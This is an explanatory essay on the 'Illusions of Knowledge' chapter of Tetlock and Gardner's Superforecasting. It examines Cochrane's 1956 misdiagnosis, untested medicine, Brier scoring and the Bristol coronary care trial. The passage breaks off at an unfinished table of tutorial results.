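# "Illusions of Knowledge": the case in Superforecasting for testing experts as medicine tests treatments

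## What does the chapter argue?

*Superforecasting* (2015), by Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner, is about predicting political and economic events, and why a few people do it much better than everyone else. Tetlock is a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania who has spent much of his career collecting predictions and checking them against what happened. Gardner is a journalist who had previously written books on risk and on pundits. The second chapter, "Illusions of Knowledge", compares expert forecasting today with medicine in the centuries before doctors tested their treatments. Tetlock and Gardner argue that forecasters, like those doctors, are confident but rarely find out whether they are right, and that forecasting now needs the kind of routine testing that medicine eventually adopted.

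Between 1984 and 2004, Tetlock asked a large group of experts, including academics and pundits, for thousands of predictions about the economy, elections, wars and other issues. On many of the questions, the average expert did little better than guessing, a result that became famous as a joke about a dart-throwing chimpanzee. Experts beat chance most easily on questions about the coming year, and their accuracy fell toward chance on questions about three to five years ahead.

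Tetlock has since grown tired of the joke. He and Gardner complain that retelling turned a finding about "many of the questions" into "all expert forecasts are useless", which they call "nonsense". One group of experts in the study had modest but real foresight, which the average hid. From 2011 Tetlock helped run the Good Judgment Project, a team in a forecasting tournament funded by an American intelligence agency. About 2% of its volunteers did so well that he named them superforecasters. The book's complaint, which is narrower than its reputation suggests, is that most forecasters have no record anyone could inspect, so the good ones are hard to tell from the bad.

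### The 1956 diagnosis

The chapter begins with a patient, Archie Cochrane (1909–1988), a Scottish doctor and epidemiologist (someone who studies disease across whole populations) who became one of the best-known champions of testing in medicine. He was an unlikely person to take a doctor's word on trust. Chalmers (2006), in *Archie Cochrane (1909-1988)*, describes him as always ready to ask medical authorities for better evidence, and reports that he once challenged a diagnosis of dementia in his sister. Further tests showed that she had porphyria, an inherited disease. In the Royal College of Physicians and Oxford Brookes University's *Professor A L Cochrane in interview with Max Blythe* (2012), Cochrane recalled that as a student he belonged to a sort of club whose members asked senior doctors what evidence they had that their treatments worked. There was very little, and the students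 found this "great fun".

In 1956 Cochrane had a small cancerous growth removed from his hand. The fullest account of what followed is in Shortform's *Archie Cochrane*, a summary of the book. Cancers of that type seldom spread, but his doctors sent him to a specialist to be safe. The specialist found a lump under his arm and recommended surgery, and Cochrane agreed. Afterward the specialist told him that the cancer had reached his chest, that the operation had removed an entire muscle, and that he did not have long to live. The pathologist had not yet reported on the removed tissue, but Cochrane believed the specialist and began to plan the time he had left. When the report arrived, it showed that the tissue from his arm and chest had never been cancerous.

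Tetlock tells the story more briefly in *Guessing Games*, on the radio program Hidden Brain, and places the mistake earlier, when Cochrane went into surgery without waiting for a biopsy result. In both versions, an eminent specialist gave a verdict before the evidence that could have settled it was available, and Cochrane, a lifelong skeptic, did not wait for that evidence. The specialist's suspicion was reasonable, since the growth on Cochrane's hand really was cancer, but he was wrong to be certain.

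### Medicine without tests

Tetlock and Gardner turn from one man's error to a whole profession's. Much of this history also appeared in the Canadian magazine The Walrus in December 2015 as *Doctors without Science*, an edited extract whose wording sometimes differs from the book's. It starts from a remark by the physician and author Druin Burch that histories of medicine record what doctors thought they were doing, but hardly ever whether they were right. When George Washington fell ill in 1799, his doctors bled him repeatedly, gave him mercury to cause diarrhea, made him vomit and blistered his skin with crushed beetles. He died, but Tetlock and Gardner concede that his death proves very little. The treatments may have killed him, done nothing, or helped but not enough. Doctors who already believed in bleeding could, and did, read any such outcome as consistent with their belief.

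Galen, physician to Roman emperors in the second century, is the chapter's extreme case. His writings were the chief authority in medicine for more than a thousand years, yet he never ran anything like a modern experiment. He defended one of his remedies in a way that no result could count against. Tetlock and Gardner quote him as saying that everyone who drinks it recovers quickly, except those it does not help, who all die, and so "it fails only in incurable cases".

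Whether Galen wrote those words is uncertain. The Walrus prints them without naming any work of his. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander, who copied the passage out in Slate Star Codex's *List Of Passages I Highlighted In My Copy Of “Superforecasting”*, was suspicious of it because it seemed like one more story about how stupid people used to be, though he admitted to knowing nothing about Galen. The quotation illustrates reasoning that nothing can refute, but it should not serve as evidence about Galen until someone traces it to a text.

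James Lind came much closer to a test. In 1747, as a ship's doctor in the British navy, he took twelve sailors with scurvy, a disease that killed many men on long voyages, and split them into six pairs. Each pair got a different treatment: vinegar, cider, sulfuric acid, seawater, a paste made from bark, or citrus fruit. The two men who ate the citrus recovered quickly. The Walrus quotes Burch's verdict that Lind did not really understand what he was doing and that even he was not convinced lemons and limes were special, though the experiment looks like the birth of modern medicine. Sailors went on getting scurvy for years. The result was understandably unpersuasive, because with only two men per treatment, one unusually hardy sailor could have made seawater look effective.

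Cochrane followed Lind's example as a prisoner of war in Salonika, where he was looking after thousands of starving men whose legs had begun to swell. He guessed that a vitamin deficiency might be the cause. He told the Royal College of Physicians and Oxford Brookes University that he lined up about twenty volunteers, numbered them off, and gave half of them yeast and the other half vitamin C. Within days, nine out of ten of the men on yeast felt better, and none of the others did. He called it "a terrible experiment" by modern standards, and he never learned why the yeast worked. But he had a comparison group, which Washington's doctors lacked, and the result helped him persuade the camp's German commanders to supply yeast for everyone.

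Lind and the young Cochrane both lacked a method for making the groups comparable. Austin Bradford Hill, the British statistician who later taught Cochrane, set one out in the twentieth century. If two groups of patients were identical and doctors treated them differently, any difference in outcome would have to come from the treatment. No two people are identical, so Hill's method, the randomized trial, lets chance decide who gets which treatment. With enough patients, the differences between people, including those nobody has thought of, roughly balance out across the groups.

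According to the chapter, a lack of doubt held medicine back for so long. It quotes the physicist Richard Feynman, who said that doubt is "not a fearful thing" but a valuable one. On page 30 of the book, as quoted in Biopolitics and Bionews' *Philip E. Tetlock* (2016), the explanation is the absence of doubt "and scientific rigor", while the magazine version mentions only doubt. The book's wording is better, because Lind had doubts, even about his own best result, and they did him no good without a way to resolve them.

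Many senior doctors resisted trials even after the Second World War. Cochrane called their attitude the God complex, and the chapter illustrates it with its best-known story, his trial of hospital care after heart attacks. He met the same attitude outside medicine. In the 1980s Margaret Thatcher's government adopted a "short, sharp shock" for young offenders, meaning a brief stay in a spartan jail under strict rules. The government introduced it throughout the justice system at once, so there was nobody to compare the offenders with. According to The Walrus, a fall in crime could have had many other causes, and a rise could have been larger without the policy. Supporters would call the policy a success and opponents would call it a failure, but neither side would know. The example extends the chapter's argument from medicine to the kind of question that political experts are paid to answer.

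### Why nobody checked

To explain why intelligent people would go for centuries without checking, Tetlock and Gardner draw mostly on the psychologist and Nobel laureate Daniel Kahneman, who distinguishes two kinds of thinking. System 1 is fast, automatic and largely unconscious, while System 2 is slow, deliberate and tiring. System 1 produces an answer before a person can examine it, and people seldom bother to examine an answer that feels strongly right. In 1956 Cochrane treated the matter as closed after the specialist's verdict, which was the quick answer, without waiting for the slow check of the pathologist's report.

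The chapter explains illusions of knowledge mainly through three habits of quick thinking. One is what Kahneman calls "what you see is all there is". People judge the evidence in front of them by how well it fits together and do not ask what is missing. A passage reproduced in Principus' *Philip Tetlock, Dan Gardner* (2022) describes intuition's "insensitivity to the quality of the evidence on which the judgment is based". Tetlock and Gardner accept that this habit can be useful, since someone who glimpses a shadow that might be a lion should run first and review the evidence afterward. But it harmed Cochrane as a patient. A cancer on the hand, a lump in the armpit and a grave-faced surgeon made a complete story, and the missing laboratory result did not make it feel any weaker. Doctors who bled their patients likewise saw people recover after bleeding but never saw how the same people would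 have done without it.

When Tetlock tells the 1956 story, he stresses substitution, which he calls "bait and switch". People faced with a hard question answer an easier one without noticing the swap. Cochrane had to judge whether he had cancer. As Tetlock explained to Hidden Brain, Cochrane instead asked himself whether this renowned specialist looked like the sort of person who would know. The answer was overwhelmingly yes, so Cochrane concluded that he had cancer. A later chapter, quoted in Bet On It's *Superforecasting on Epistemic Bait and Switch*, applies the idea to the American intelligence agencies' mistaken judgment about Iraq. It is hard to say whether the judgment was reasonable given what the agencies knew, so people answer the easier question of whether it was correct and believe they have dealt with both.

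Substitution is not always a mistake, as the chapter's own example of climate change shows. People who cannot assess the science ask what most climate scientists believe and adopt the answer. Biopolitics and Bionews sensibly objects that this may well give the right result, and asks what else a non-expert could do. Trusting a specialist is often a patient's best option too. It was a poor choice in 1956 because a better source of evidence existed and would soon produce results.

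Confirmation bias is the third habit. People look for evidence that supports the first plausible explanation they find, seldom look for evidence against it, and find reasons to dismiss any that turns up. The chapter's model example is the line attributed to Galen, which counts every patient who died as one whom nothing could have saved. The bias comes from an urge to explain. "Illusions of Knowledge" treats this urge as mostly a good thing, but warns that people go straight from having no idea to having a clear and confident explanation, without first treating it as one possibility among several. A scientist, by contrast, should be able to answer the question "What would convince me I am wrong?"

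All of this is interpretation after the fact. Nobody measured what went on in Cochrane's mind in 1956, or in Galen's, and a doctor's income and reputation could discourage testing even if System 1 played no part. The authors don't dismiss intuition, which serves a chess champion well. Their argument requires only that the feeling of knowing something can be just as strong when the evidence is poor. If so, a forecaster's confidence cannot replace a record of results.

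### From vague words to scores

The chapter's comparison with medicine culminates in the line "forecasting in the twenty-first century looks too much like nineteenth-century medicine", which Principus also quotes. Forecasters have many theories and arguments, but hardly anyone measures how accurate their forecasts are. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, conceded when introducing the book that this criticism also applies to think tanks.

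Measuring experts' accuracy is harder than it sounds, mainly because their forecasts are often vague. Tetlock's example on Hidden Brain is a pundit who sees a "distinct possibility" that Russia will move on Estonia. The pundit can claim to have predicted the move if it happens, or to have only called it possible if it doesn't. People asked to turn the phrase into a number give anything from about 20% to about 80%. In *Edge Master Class 2015* (2015), Tetlock gave an even wider range for "could" and "might", from about 10% to about 85%. The book describes a more consequential case from March 1951, when American intelligence analysts reported a "serious possibility" of a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, who led the team, had odds of about 65 to 35 in mind. According to Slate Star Codex, when he asked his analysts what they had meant, their answers ran from 20% to 80%, though they had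 all agreed to the phrase.

People cannot learn from a forecast that nobody can mark right or wrong. People also misremember their forecasts. In 1988 Tetlock asked experts how likely it was that the Soviet Communist Party would lose its monopoly on power within five years. After the Soviet Union collapsed, he asked them to recall their answers, and on average they remembered a figure 31 percentage points higher than they had given. Weather forecasters do learn, because they make many forecasts, check them routinely and adjust their methods. This is how they know that a two-day forecast is usually good and an eight-day forecast is not.

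A forecast can be scored only if it gives a definite outcome, a date and a numerical probability. Few well-known commentators want to supply these. Tetlock recalled that more than 90% of the pundits Gardner invited to join the tournament declined, and some explained that they did not really make predictions. Their accuracy remains unknown, which does not mean it is poor. Tetlock and Gardner say there are no hard facts about the track record of Tom Friedman, the *New York Times* columnist, and they do not call him a bad forecaster.

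The book leaves the method of scoring to its third chapter, "Keeping Score". One of the two ideas behind it is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often things happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events an 80% chance, about 80% of them happen. Judging calibration takes many forecasts. Hillary Clinton's defeat in 2016 did not show that someone who gave her a 70% chance was wrong, because events with a 70% chance fail to happen three times in ten.

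The other is the Brier score, named after Glenn Brier, who worked out the mathematics in 1950. A scorer records 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that does not, subtracts the stated probability, squares the difference, and averages the squares over all the forecasts. A lower score is better. Suppose six of ten events happen, and three forecasters each give a single probability for all ten.

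| Probability stated each time | Six events that happen | Four that do not | Brier score | Book's version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6 × 0.01 = 0.06 | 4 × 0.81 = 3.24 | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| 50% | 6 × 0.25 = 1.50 | 4 × 0.25 = 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 6 × 0.16 = 0.96 | 4 × 0.36 = 1.44 | 0.24 | 0.48 |

The confident forecaster expected most of the events to happen, and most of them did, but this forecaster still scores worse than one who said 50% every time, because squaring the errors penalizes large misses heavily. If a forecaster gives the same probability *q* every time and a share *f* of the events happens, the score is *f*(1 − *f*) + (*q* − *f*)². Here *f* is 0.6, so the first term is 0.24 whatever *q* is. The second term is the penalty for poor calibration, which is 0.09 at 90%, 0.01 at 50%, and zero at 60%.

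Perfect calibration therefore improved the third forecaster's score very little. To score better, a forecaster must distinguish events that will happen from those that won't, an ability the book calls resolution. Someone who gave 90% to the six events that happened and 10% to the four that did not would score 0.01.

The book's scores are twice as large as those on the 0-to-1 scale because its formula adds the squared gap for the event happening to the squared gap for its not happening, and the two are equal in a yes-or-no question. The book's scale runs from 0 to 2, and guessing scores 0.5. Doug Lorch, a former IBM programmer who came fifth of 2,800 in the Good Judgment Project's first year, scored 0.22 on the book's scale, or 0.11 on the 0-to-1 scale. A score means little by itself because some questions are much easier than others, so a fair comparison needs forecasters who have answered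 the same questions.

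## What happened in Cochrane's heart attack trial?

The chapter's best-known story concerns coronary care units, hospital wards that closely monitor people who have just had a heart attack. Desmond Julian opened the first one in Sydney in 1961. According to the review *Cardiac intensive care unit*, the main cause of death in these patients was a disturbed heart rhythm. Julian wanted an alarm that would detect the disturbance, and nurses who could treat it without waiting for a doctor. Other hospitals soon copied the idea. The idea was plausible, and many cardiologists came to think patients were obviously safer in such a unit than at home.

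Cochrane told the story in his 1989 memoir. *On failing well* (Lamont, 2014), a post on the *British Medical Journal*'s blog, quotes the passage from page 211. Partway through a trial that compared coronary care units with home care, slightly fewer of the patients treated at home had died, though the difference was far too small to be statistically significant. Cochrane "rather wickedly" wrote two reports, one with the true results and one with the two groups' deaths swapped. Before a committee meeting, he showed the false report to some cardiologists in an anteroom. They told him that they had always thought him unethical and that he must stop the trial at once. He let them go on for a while, then apologized and gave them the true results. He challenged them to demand, just as vehemently, that coronary care units stop immediately. There was "dead silence", and Cochrane felt rather sick,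 because these were his colleagues.

### How the story changed in the telling

The version in *Superforecasting*, which Slate Star Codex copied out, is neater. In the book, Cochrane proposes the trial, doctors balk, he refuses to back down and "he got his trial". He then plays his trick on the same cardiologists who had tried to stop him, and emphasizes to them that the difference was not statistically significant. In the memoir passage, he tells his readers this but does not say that he told the cardiologists. The book's version makes the cardiologists look much worse, because they want to stop the trial even after hearing that the result could easily be chance, rather than simply taking fright at seeing more deaths on one side.

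The economist Tim Harford told a livelier version four years before the book, in his TED talk *Trial, error and the God complex* (Harford, 2011). In his telling, Cochrane gathers all his colleagues around a table and announces that they were right and he was wrong. The doctors pound the table and accuse him of killing people, and he replies that their hospitals are the ones killing people. The memoir passage contains none of this dialogue. Cochrane himself also called the difference insignificant, so it could not show that hospitals were killing anyone.

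Harford's talk is also the earliest known source for the claim that Cochrane spoke of a "God complex". Harford defines it as an overwhelming belief that one's solution is infallibly right, no matter how complicated the problem. He says that Cochrane "had a name for it", but does not say where Cochrane used the name. A year later Richard Robbins repeated the attribution, citing only Harford's talk, in a profile of Cochrane for the *General Medicine* section of SWJPCC, an American journal of lung and critical care medicine. The phrase does not occur in the memoir passage or in Cochrane's 1987 interview with the Royal College of Physicians and Oxford Brookes University, in which he complained freely about cardiologists.

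Tetlock and Gardner therefore did not coin the phrase, and the only evidence that Cochrane used it is one unsourced remark. He may well have used it elsewhere, but Harford's talk is a weak authority for his exact words because Harford changes other details too. In the account of Cochrane's prison camp experiment that opens the talk, the cure is Marmite, a British yeast spread, and it works because of vitamin B12. Cochrane spoke only of yeast from the black market, and never knew why it worked.

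### Who ran the trial

The retellings also make Cochrane more successful than he was. By his own account in 1987, he and Gordon Mather, a hospital physician in Bristol, wanted to compare home care with coronary care units but expected their local ethics committees to refuse. The Medical Research Council and the Department of Health wanted the trial done, so they set up a committee in London. It invited Britain's heart consultants to bring any evidence that coronary care did good, and gave Cochrane and Mather the job of demolishing it. Cochrane thought the two-day hearing was "great fun". The chairman concluded that there was no evidence of benefit, so a trial must be ethical.

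Cochrane went home delighted. The next day the cardiologists in Cardiff told him that they didn't care what anyone had said in London and would not take part. He never changed their minds. Mather ran the trial in Bristol instead, with Cochrane's help. *Home Care of Myocardial Infarction* (Mather, 1969), an early report on the Bristol patients, credits Cochrane with statistical help. The final report, *Myocardial infarction* (Mather, Morgan and colleagues, 1976), thanks him for help with planning and for criticism and advice, but does not list him as an author. The resistance that the book describes was therefore real, and it kept the trial out of Cochrane's own city.

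### What the trial found

The trial began in Bristol in October 1966 and spread to Exeter, Torbay and Plymouth over the next eighteen months. It took men under 70 who had suffered a heart attack in the previous 48 hours. The researchers left out women because they thought home care would be difficult for most of them "for social reasons". In all, 458 family doctors agreed to take part.

A family doctor who suspected a heart attack could send the patient to hospital, keep him at home, or, if he thought either place would do equally well, open a sealed envelope containing a randomly chosen instruction. Patients whose envelope said "hospital" spent at least 48 hours in a coronary care unit, with constant monitoring, drugs for disturbed heart rhythms and a defibrillator at hand, before moving to an ordinary ward. Patients whose envelope said "home" stayed there under their own doctor's care,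 and a research doctor visited to confirm the diagnosis with heart tracings and blood tests. (The book says that patients were "sent home", but these men had not yet gone to hospital.) If a home patient later had to go into hospital, the researchers still counted him in the home group. Moving such patients to the hospital group would have improved the home group's results simply by removing men who were doing badly.

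The researchers studied 1,895 confirmed cases, and the envelopes decided the place of care for 450 of them. The two groups were similar in age, history of heart disease and the share with low blood pressure at the start. Mather and colleagues counted these deaths:

| Time since the heart attack | Home (226 men) | Hospital (224 men) |
|---|---|---|
| First day | 1 | 4 |
| Rest of the first week | 7 | 11 |
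| Rest of the first 28 days | 18 | 16 |
| **Total by 28 days** | **26 (12%)** | **31 (14%)** |
| From 28 to 330 days | 18 | 27 |
| **Total by 330 days** | **44 (20%)** | **58 (27%)** |

Home care had the lower death rate at both dates, but chance alone can produce a gap between two equally good treatments. The researchers lost track of six men in each group. Among the rest, 44 of 220 in the home group had died by 330 days, compared with 58 of 218 in the hospital group, a gap of 6.6 percentage points. With groups of this size, the standard error of the gap (its typical error from chance) is about 4 points, and a 95% interval extends roughly two standard errors either way. The published interval ran from 14.5 points in favor of home to 1.3 points in favor of hospital, so it included the possibility of no difference.

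The timing of the deaths is another reason for caution. At 28 days the groups were only five deaths apart. The gap grew by another nine deaths later, long after most of the hospital patients had left the coronary care unit, and it is hard to see how two days there could have caused the increase.

The interval counted much more against the cardiologists' view than against the view that the place of care made little difference. If the units had saved many lives among men like these, the hospital group should have done clearly better, but a hospital advantage of more than about one percentage point at 330 days fell outside the interval. The trial could not establish whether the units were useless or slightly harmful, but it did not support the claim that sending such patients home would be obviously wrong.

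Mather and colleagues went somewhat further and recommended home care particularly for older patients with uncomplicated attacks. Among men of 60 and over whose blood pressure was not low at the start, 15 of 86 died in the home group and 32 of 101 in the hospital group, a statistically significant difference. But they had also divided the patients by medical history, blood pressure and time to first treatment, and anyone who makes enough comparisons will find one that looks significant by chance. A result like this is a good reason to run another trial in older men before making a rule about where to treat them.

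### Objections and later evidence

The trial's main weakness is that doctors chose which patients to randomize. They had a choice about where to treat 1,438 of the men, but they randomized only 31% of them. They chose hospital for 837 of the others and home for 151. Mather and colleagues argued that the randomized men were broadly typical of the rest, except that more of the others had low blood pressure, which was dangerous in either place. Still, doctors randomized a man only when they thought home and hospital equally suitable for him, so the finding of little difference is not evidence about men whose doctors considered them too ill to stay at home.

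Timing was also a problem. When the researchers planned the trial in 1965, they thought that coronary care in the first 48 hours might save lives. Later research showed that the period of extreme risk was the first hour or two, and only 99 of the randomized men were known to have seen a doctor that early. Among those seen within an hour, 9 of 22 in the home group died, compared with 7 of 24 in the hospital group, which reversed the overall result. Among those seen in the second hour, 2 of 21 in the home group died, compared with 7 of 28 in the hospital group. The researchers acknowledged that these numbers were too small to support either side. They called for further trials in patients who reach a doctor quickly, since a unit with a defibrillator ought to help them most.

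The trial also compared home care with a package that included an ambulance ride, a coronary care unit and then an ordinary ward. Mather's team suspected that the stress of the move might itself do harm. Cochrane had challenged the cardiologists to say that hospitals should close their coronary care units, but even a clear win for home care would not have shown that, because nobody had compared the units with ordinary wards.

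In 1971 Mather and his team reported on the first 343 randomized cases and said that doctors should reconsider routinely admitting heart attack patients to hospital. A joint working party of the Royal College of Physicians and the British Cardiac Society dismissed the study's results because of "design defects", according to *A meta-analysis of “hospital in the home”* (Dickson, 2013), a letter to an Australian medical journal that does not name the defects. The working party reported in 1975, so it cannot have considered the full results, which appeared the following year. Cochrane remembered that the College "took rather a poor view" of the trial, which had little effect in the end.

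Dickson cites a second randomized trial of home and hospital care, published by Hill, Hampton and Mitchell in 1978. *Morphine, Oxygen, Nitrates, and Mortality Reducing Pharmacological Treatment for Acute Coronary Syndrome* credits the units with a fall in hospital deaths from 29% in the 1960s to 15% some two decades later. But that is a before-and-after comparison, like the one Thatcher's government would have had to rely on for its young offenders. Other treatments also changed over those years, and hospitals may have begun to admit milder cases.

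None of this is a reason to stay at home with a heart attack today, because hospitals can now reopen the blocked artery, using drugs that dissolve the clot or a small balloon passed into the vessel, and the sooner they do it the better. *Feasibility of management of hemodynamically stable patients with acute myocardial infarction* reports that in France, between 1995 and 2015, deaths within 30 days of the most severe type of heart attack fell from 14% to 3%, and attributes such improvements mainly to early reopening of the artery and established drug treatments. Mather's hospital patients had no such treatment. According to the same study, it is still unknown whether a coronary care unit adds any benefit once doctors have reopened the artery.

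### What the anecdote proves

The cardiologists in the anteroom appear to have used one standard for a result they liked and another for a result they didn't. In their view, a small difference in favor of their units was enough to justify ending the trial, but the same difference in favor of home care was not enough to justify closing the units. Scott Alexander, who calls the story "the key to everything" on Slate Star Codex, thinks the cardiologists started from the belief that more cardiology is better. In his reading, they had no fixed rule for how good a study must be or how large a difference makes a trial unethical, and adopted whatever rule supported that belief. He suspects they would have called the experiment flawed and the difference a coincidence if Cochrane had shown them the true figures first.

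Nobody knows how the cardiologists would have reacted to the true report alone, because Cochrane showed the same people the false one first. Their silence may have come partly from embarrassment or anger at the trick. A better experiment would have shown each report to a different, randomly chosen group of cardiologists. The story also rests on Cochrane's own account from about twenty years later, and he did not mention the trick when he described the trial in the 1987 interview.

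Alexander himself gives the best defense of the cardiologists. If a sonar scan of Loch Ness finds no monster, he assumes the scan is probably accurate, but if one did find a monster, he would wonder about a hoax. Someone with strong reasons for a belief is right to be more suspicious of evidence against it. Suppose a cardiologist is 95% sure (odds of 19 to 1) that the units save lives, and a small difference in favor of either treatment is twice as likely if that treatment is actually better. By Bayes' rule, a result that favors the units doubles the odds to 38 to 1, or about 97%, while one that favors home care halves them to 9.5 to 1, or about 90%. The cardiologist can reasonably keep believing that the units save lives after either result.

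The cardiologist cannot reasonably treat the first report as decisive and the second as meaningless, since each changes the odds by the same factor. The defense also depends on where the 95% came from. People who doubt the Loch Ness monster can point to a great deal of biology and many failed searches. The cardiologists had a plausible theory and some hospital statistics with no comparison group, and when the London committee asked for evidence that the units did any good, it found none. The cardiologists had reason to hope that the units worked, but their belief had never been fairly tested, so it did not justify calling the first fair test unethical.

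Supporters of home care also read too much into early results. In 1969, with only 99 men randomized, Mather reported that 9% of those treated at home and 16% of those treated in hospital had died within 28 days. (Cochrane's passage gives no figures, so there is no way to tell whether these were the numbers he swapped.) Mather acknowledged that the difference was not statistically significant, but still wrote that home treatment "may even be preferable".

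## How far does the comparison with medicine hold?

Tetlock and Gardner's history of medicine is partly right. Scoring a forecaster is less like testing a treatment than the chapter implies, because a score and a randomized trial measure different things.

### Did testing make medicine advance?

On Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander quotes a passage from *Superforecasting* saying that physicians finally turned to scientific testing, "and medicine finally started to make rapid advances". He calls this "horribly wrong" as written. He dates evidence-based medicine, the movement to base treatment on trial results rather than doctors' impressions, to Cochrane's first book in the 1970s, and says it took off in the 1980s and 1990s. By then progress was slowing. In psychiatry, his own field, the first antidepressants and antipsychotics arrived in the 1950s and the benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives,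 in the 1960s. The last new drugs he would call revolutionary, the first SSRI antidepressants, date from the early 1980s.

Researchers may have found the easy drugs first. Alexander also describes a bolder argument, which he isn't sure he believes, that modern trials hold medicine back. Doctors once tried their ideas freely and kept a drug only if patients obviously improved. A new drug now needs trials that can take ten years and cost $100 million, and a company can win acceptance for a drug with a tiny but statistically significant benefit.

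Alexander's dates fit the movement, but randomized trials are older. Chalmers (2013), in *The UK Medical Research Council and clinical trials, 1934-1960*, credits the Council with exceptionally important work on trial methods from 1944 onward. The Council's most famous trial, published in 1948, tested the antibiotic streptomycin against tuberculosis of the lungs. Crofton (2004), who coordinated the trial at one hospital, describes it in *The MRC randomized trial of streptomycin and its legacy*. Many patients died of the disease but others recovered with bed rest alone, so a doctor who gave the drug and saw a patient improve would have learned little about whether it worked. Britain could afford only a small supply of the drug, and Austin Bradford Hill argued that in these circumstances it would be unethical not to make a proper comparison.

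The streptomycin trial used random numbers and sealed envelopes to assign 55 tuberculosis patients to the drug with bed rest and 52 to bed rest alone. Three specialists graded the X-rays without knowing who had received the drug. Within six months, 4 patients in the streptomycin group and 15 in the other group had died. The drug's advantage then faded because the bacteria had become resistant, and over the next six months eight more patients died in the streptomycin group and nine in the other. Doctors soon learned that giving a second drug alongside streptomycin reduced resistance. A later trial found no evidence that bed rest, the long-accepted treatment, helped patients who were taking the drugs. By 1964 Crofton's team in Edinburgh had reported curing every patient with tuberculosis of the lungs, which had recently killed half of those who developed it. Crofton credits this success to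 trials, laboratory study of resistance and well-organized services. Cochrane awarded tuberculosis specialists his "gold medal" for basing their practice on reliable research.

Other specialties followed, and by 1957 the Council was planning randomized trials of cancer treatments, according to *As Depressing As It Was Predictable*, a history of British lung cancer research. The drugs that Alexander admires therefore appeared while trials were already spreading, at least in Britain. His dates do not show that trials slowed discovery, or that they caused it. A trial tests a drug that somebody has already found, and Selman Waksman and Albert Schatz found streptomycin by systematically searching soil microbes. Tetlock and Gardner acknowledge in The Walrus that medicine had germ theory and the X-ray before it had trials. The phrase "rapid advances" overstates how much trials contributed to discovery,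 but trials did help doctors tell which discoveries worked and how to use them.

Doctors can sometimes tell whether a treatment works without a trial. The Council's committee gave streptomycin to patients with tuberculous meningitis without a control group, because nearly everyone with that disease had died and any recovery was convincing. Critics of evidence-based medicine often point out that nobody has run a randomized trial of parachutes. *The Parachute Problem* examines a less clear-cut case, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood of newborns whose lungs are failing. The surgeon Robert Bartlett reported that 25 of 45 babies survived on it, and believed that at most 10% of such babies would have lived without it. Most of his critics accepted that the machine could keep babies alive, but doubted that so many of these babies would have died without it. Nobody had figures for equally ill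 babies treated without it.

Trials are most useful when the benefit is too small for any one doctor to notice. *An inflection point in global public health* gives the example of modest reductions in heart disease, stroke and cancer, which matter a great deal across a large population. This answers Alexander's complaint about small effects well, but it doesn't answer his complaint about cost.

### What doctors found when they checked

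The chapter is more convincing when it warns that confident experts may be wrong. In the 1980s cardiologists knew that heart attack patients who had frequent extra heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed the extra beats, so it seemed obvious that they would save lives. Prasad and Cifu recount in *The reversal of cardiology practices* (2013) that many doctors thought it unethical to risk giving a patient a placebo, and that the trial of the drugs, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), was slow to recruit. After an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%), according to NEJM Journal Watch's *Final Report CAST Study* (1991).

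The drugs suppressed the extra heartbeats as expected, but they also killed patients. According to *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (1990), earlier records on more than 3,000 patients showed no sign of this danger. Heart attack patients often die of disturbed rhythms anyway, so a doctor cannot tell from a single death whether the drug was responsible. Only a comparison group could show that more patients were dying than would have died without the drugs.

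CAST was an extreme case, but established practices often failed when tested. Prasad, Vandross and colleagues (2013), in *A decade of reversal*, reviewed every original article that one leading journal published from 2001 to 2010 and found 363 that tested an established medical practice. Of these, 146 (40%) found the practice no better than a lesser treatment or none, 138 (38%) confirmed that it worked, and the other 79 were inconclusive. Prasad and Cifu's article misprints the 40% as 46% and suggests on that basis that nearly half of medical practices may be wrong.

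Even the correct figure does not support that conclusion, because researchers are more likely to test practices they doubt and a leading journal may prefer surprising results. The share also varies by field. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* found only 64 reversals (13%) among 495 randomized trials of established practice in major cancer journals from 2009 to 2018. In the ten-year review, established practices passed about as often as they failed. An untested practice or an unscored forecaster is therefore not necessarily bad.

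Test results also did not always change what experts recommended. In *Exposing the dangers to patients of medical reviews and textbooks that ignore scientific principles*, Rennie and Chalmers (2009) describe a comparison of thirty years of expert advice on heart attacks with the trial evidence available at the time. After the combined trials could have shown that clot-dissolving drugs worked, it took another 13 years for more than half of the experts to recommend them. If forecasting is similar, publishing scores will not be enough to make people listen to the best forecasters.

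### A score is not a trial

A randomized trial can show what caused a difference between two groups, but scoring a forecaster involves no control group, so the score cannot show whether a good result came from knowledge, method or luck.

Scoring experts is closer to checking a diagnostic test than to testing a treatment. To check a diagnostic test, researchers give it to many patients, use a more reliable method to establish who has the disease, and count how often the test was right. The chapter's two main stories about Cochrane differ in the same way, since his heart attack study tested a treatment and his cancer scare involved a diagnosis. To score the specialist who diagnosed him, someone would have had to compare many of the specialist's verdicts with the pathologists' reports.

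Tetlock judged superforecasters this way in his 2015 master class, using their hit rates and false alarm rates. Suppose any forecast above 50% counts as a "yes". The hit rate is the share of events that happened which got a yes, and the false alarm rate is the same share for events that did not happen. A lower cutoff, such as 30%, raises both rates. With guesswork they rise together, while a skilled forecaster gets many hits before getting many false alarms. By a measure of this kind, superforecasters looking 400 days ahead did about as well as ordinary participants looking 80 days ahead.

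Luck matters less when forecasters answer many questions over several years. The book puts the correlation between forecasters' results in one year and the next at about 0.65, which is far more than luck would produce. But a forecaster's consistency does not explain why the forecasts are good, so the Good Judgment Project ran randomized trials to find out.

Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, report on four tournaments held between 2011 and 2015. Volunteers took reasoning tests and were then randomly assigned to a tutorial of at most an hour or to none. Each year they could choose which of 100 to 150 questions to answer, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date. The tutorial's most useful advice was probably to begin with a comparison class, a set of similar past cases. Tetlock's example on Hidden Brain is a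 wedding guest who sees a happy couple and puts their chance of divorce at 5%. The guest would do better to start with the divorce rate among similar couples, perhaps 40% over ten years, and then adjust for what is special about this pair.

The table gives average Brier scores on the book's scale, where lower is better and guessing scores 0.5.

| Tournament | No tutorial | Tutorial | Improvement |
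|---|---|---|---|
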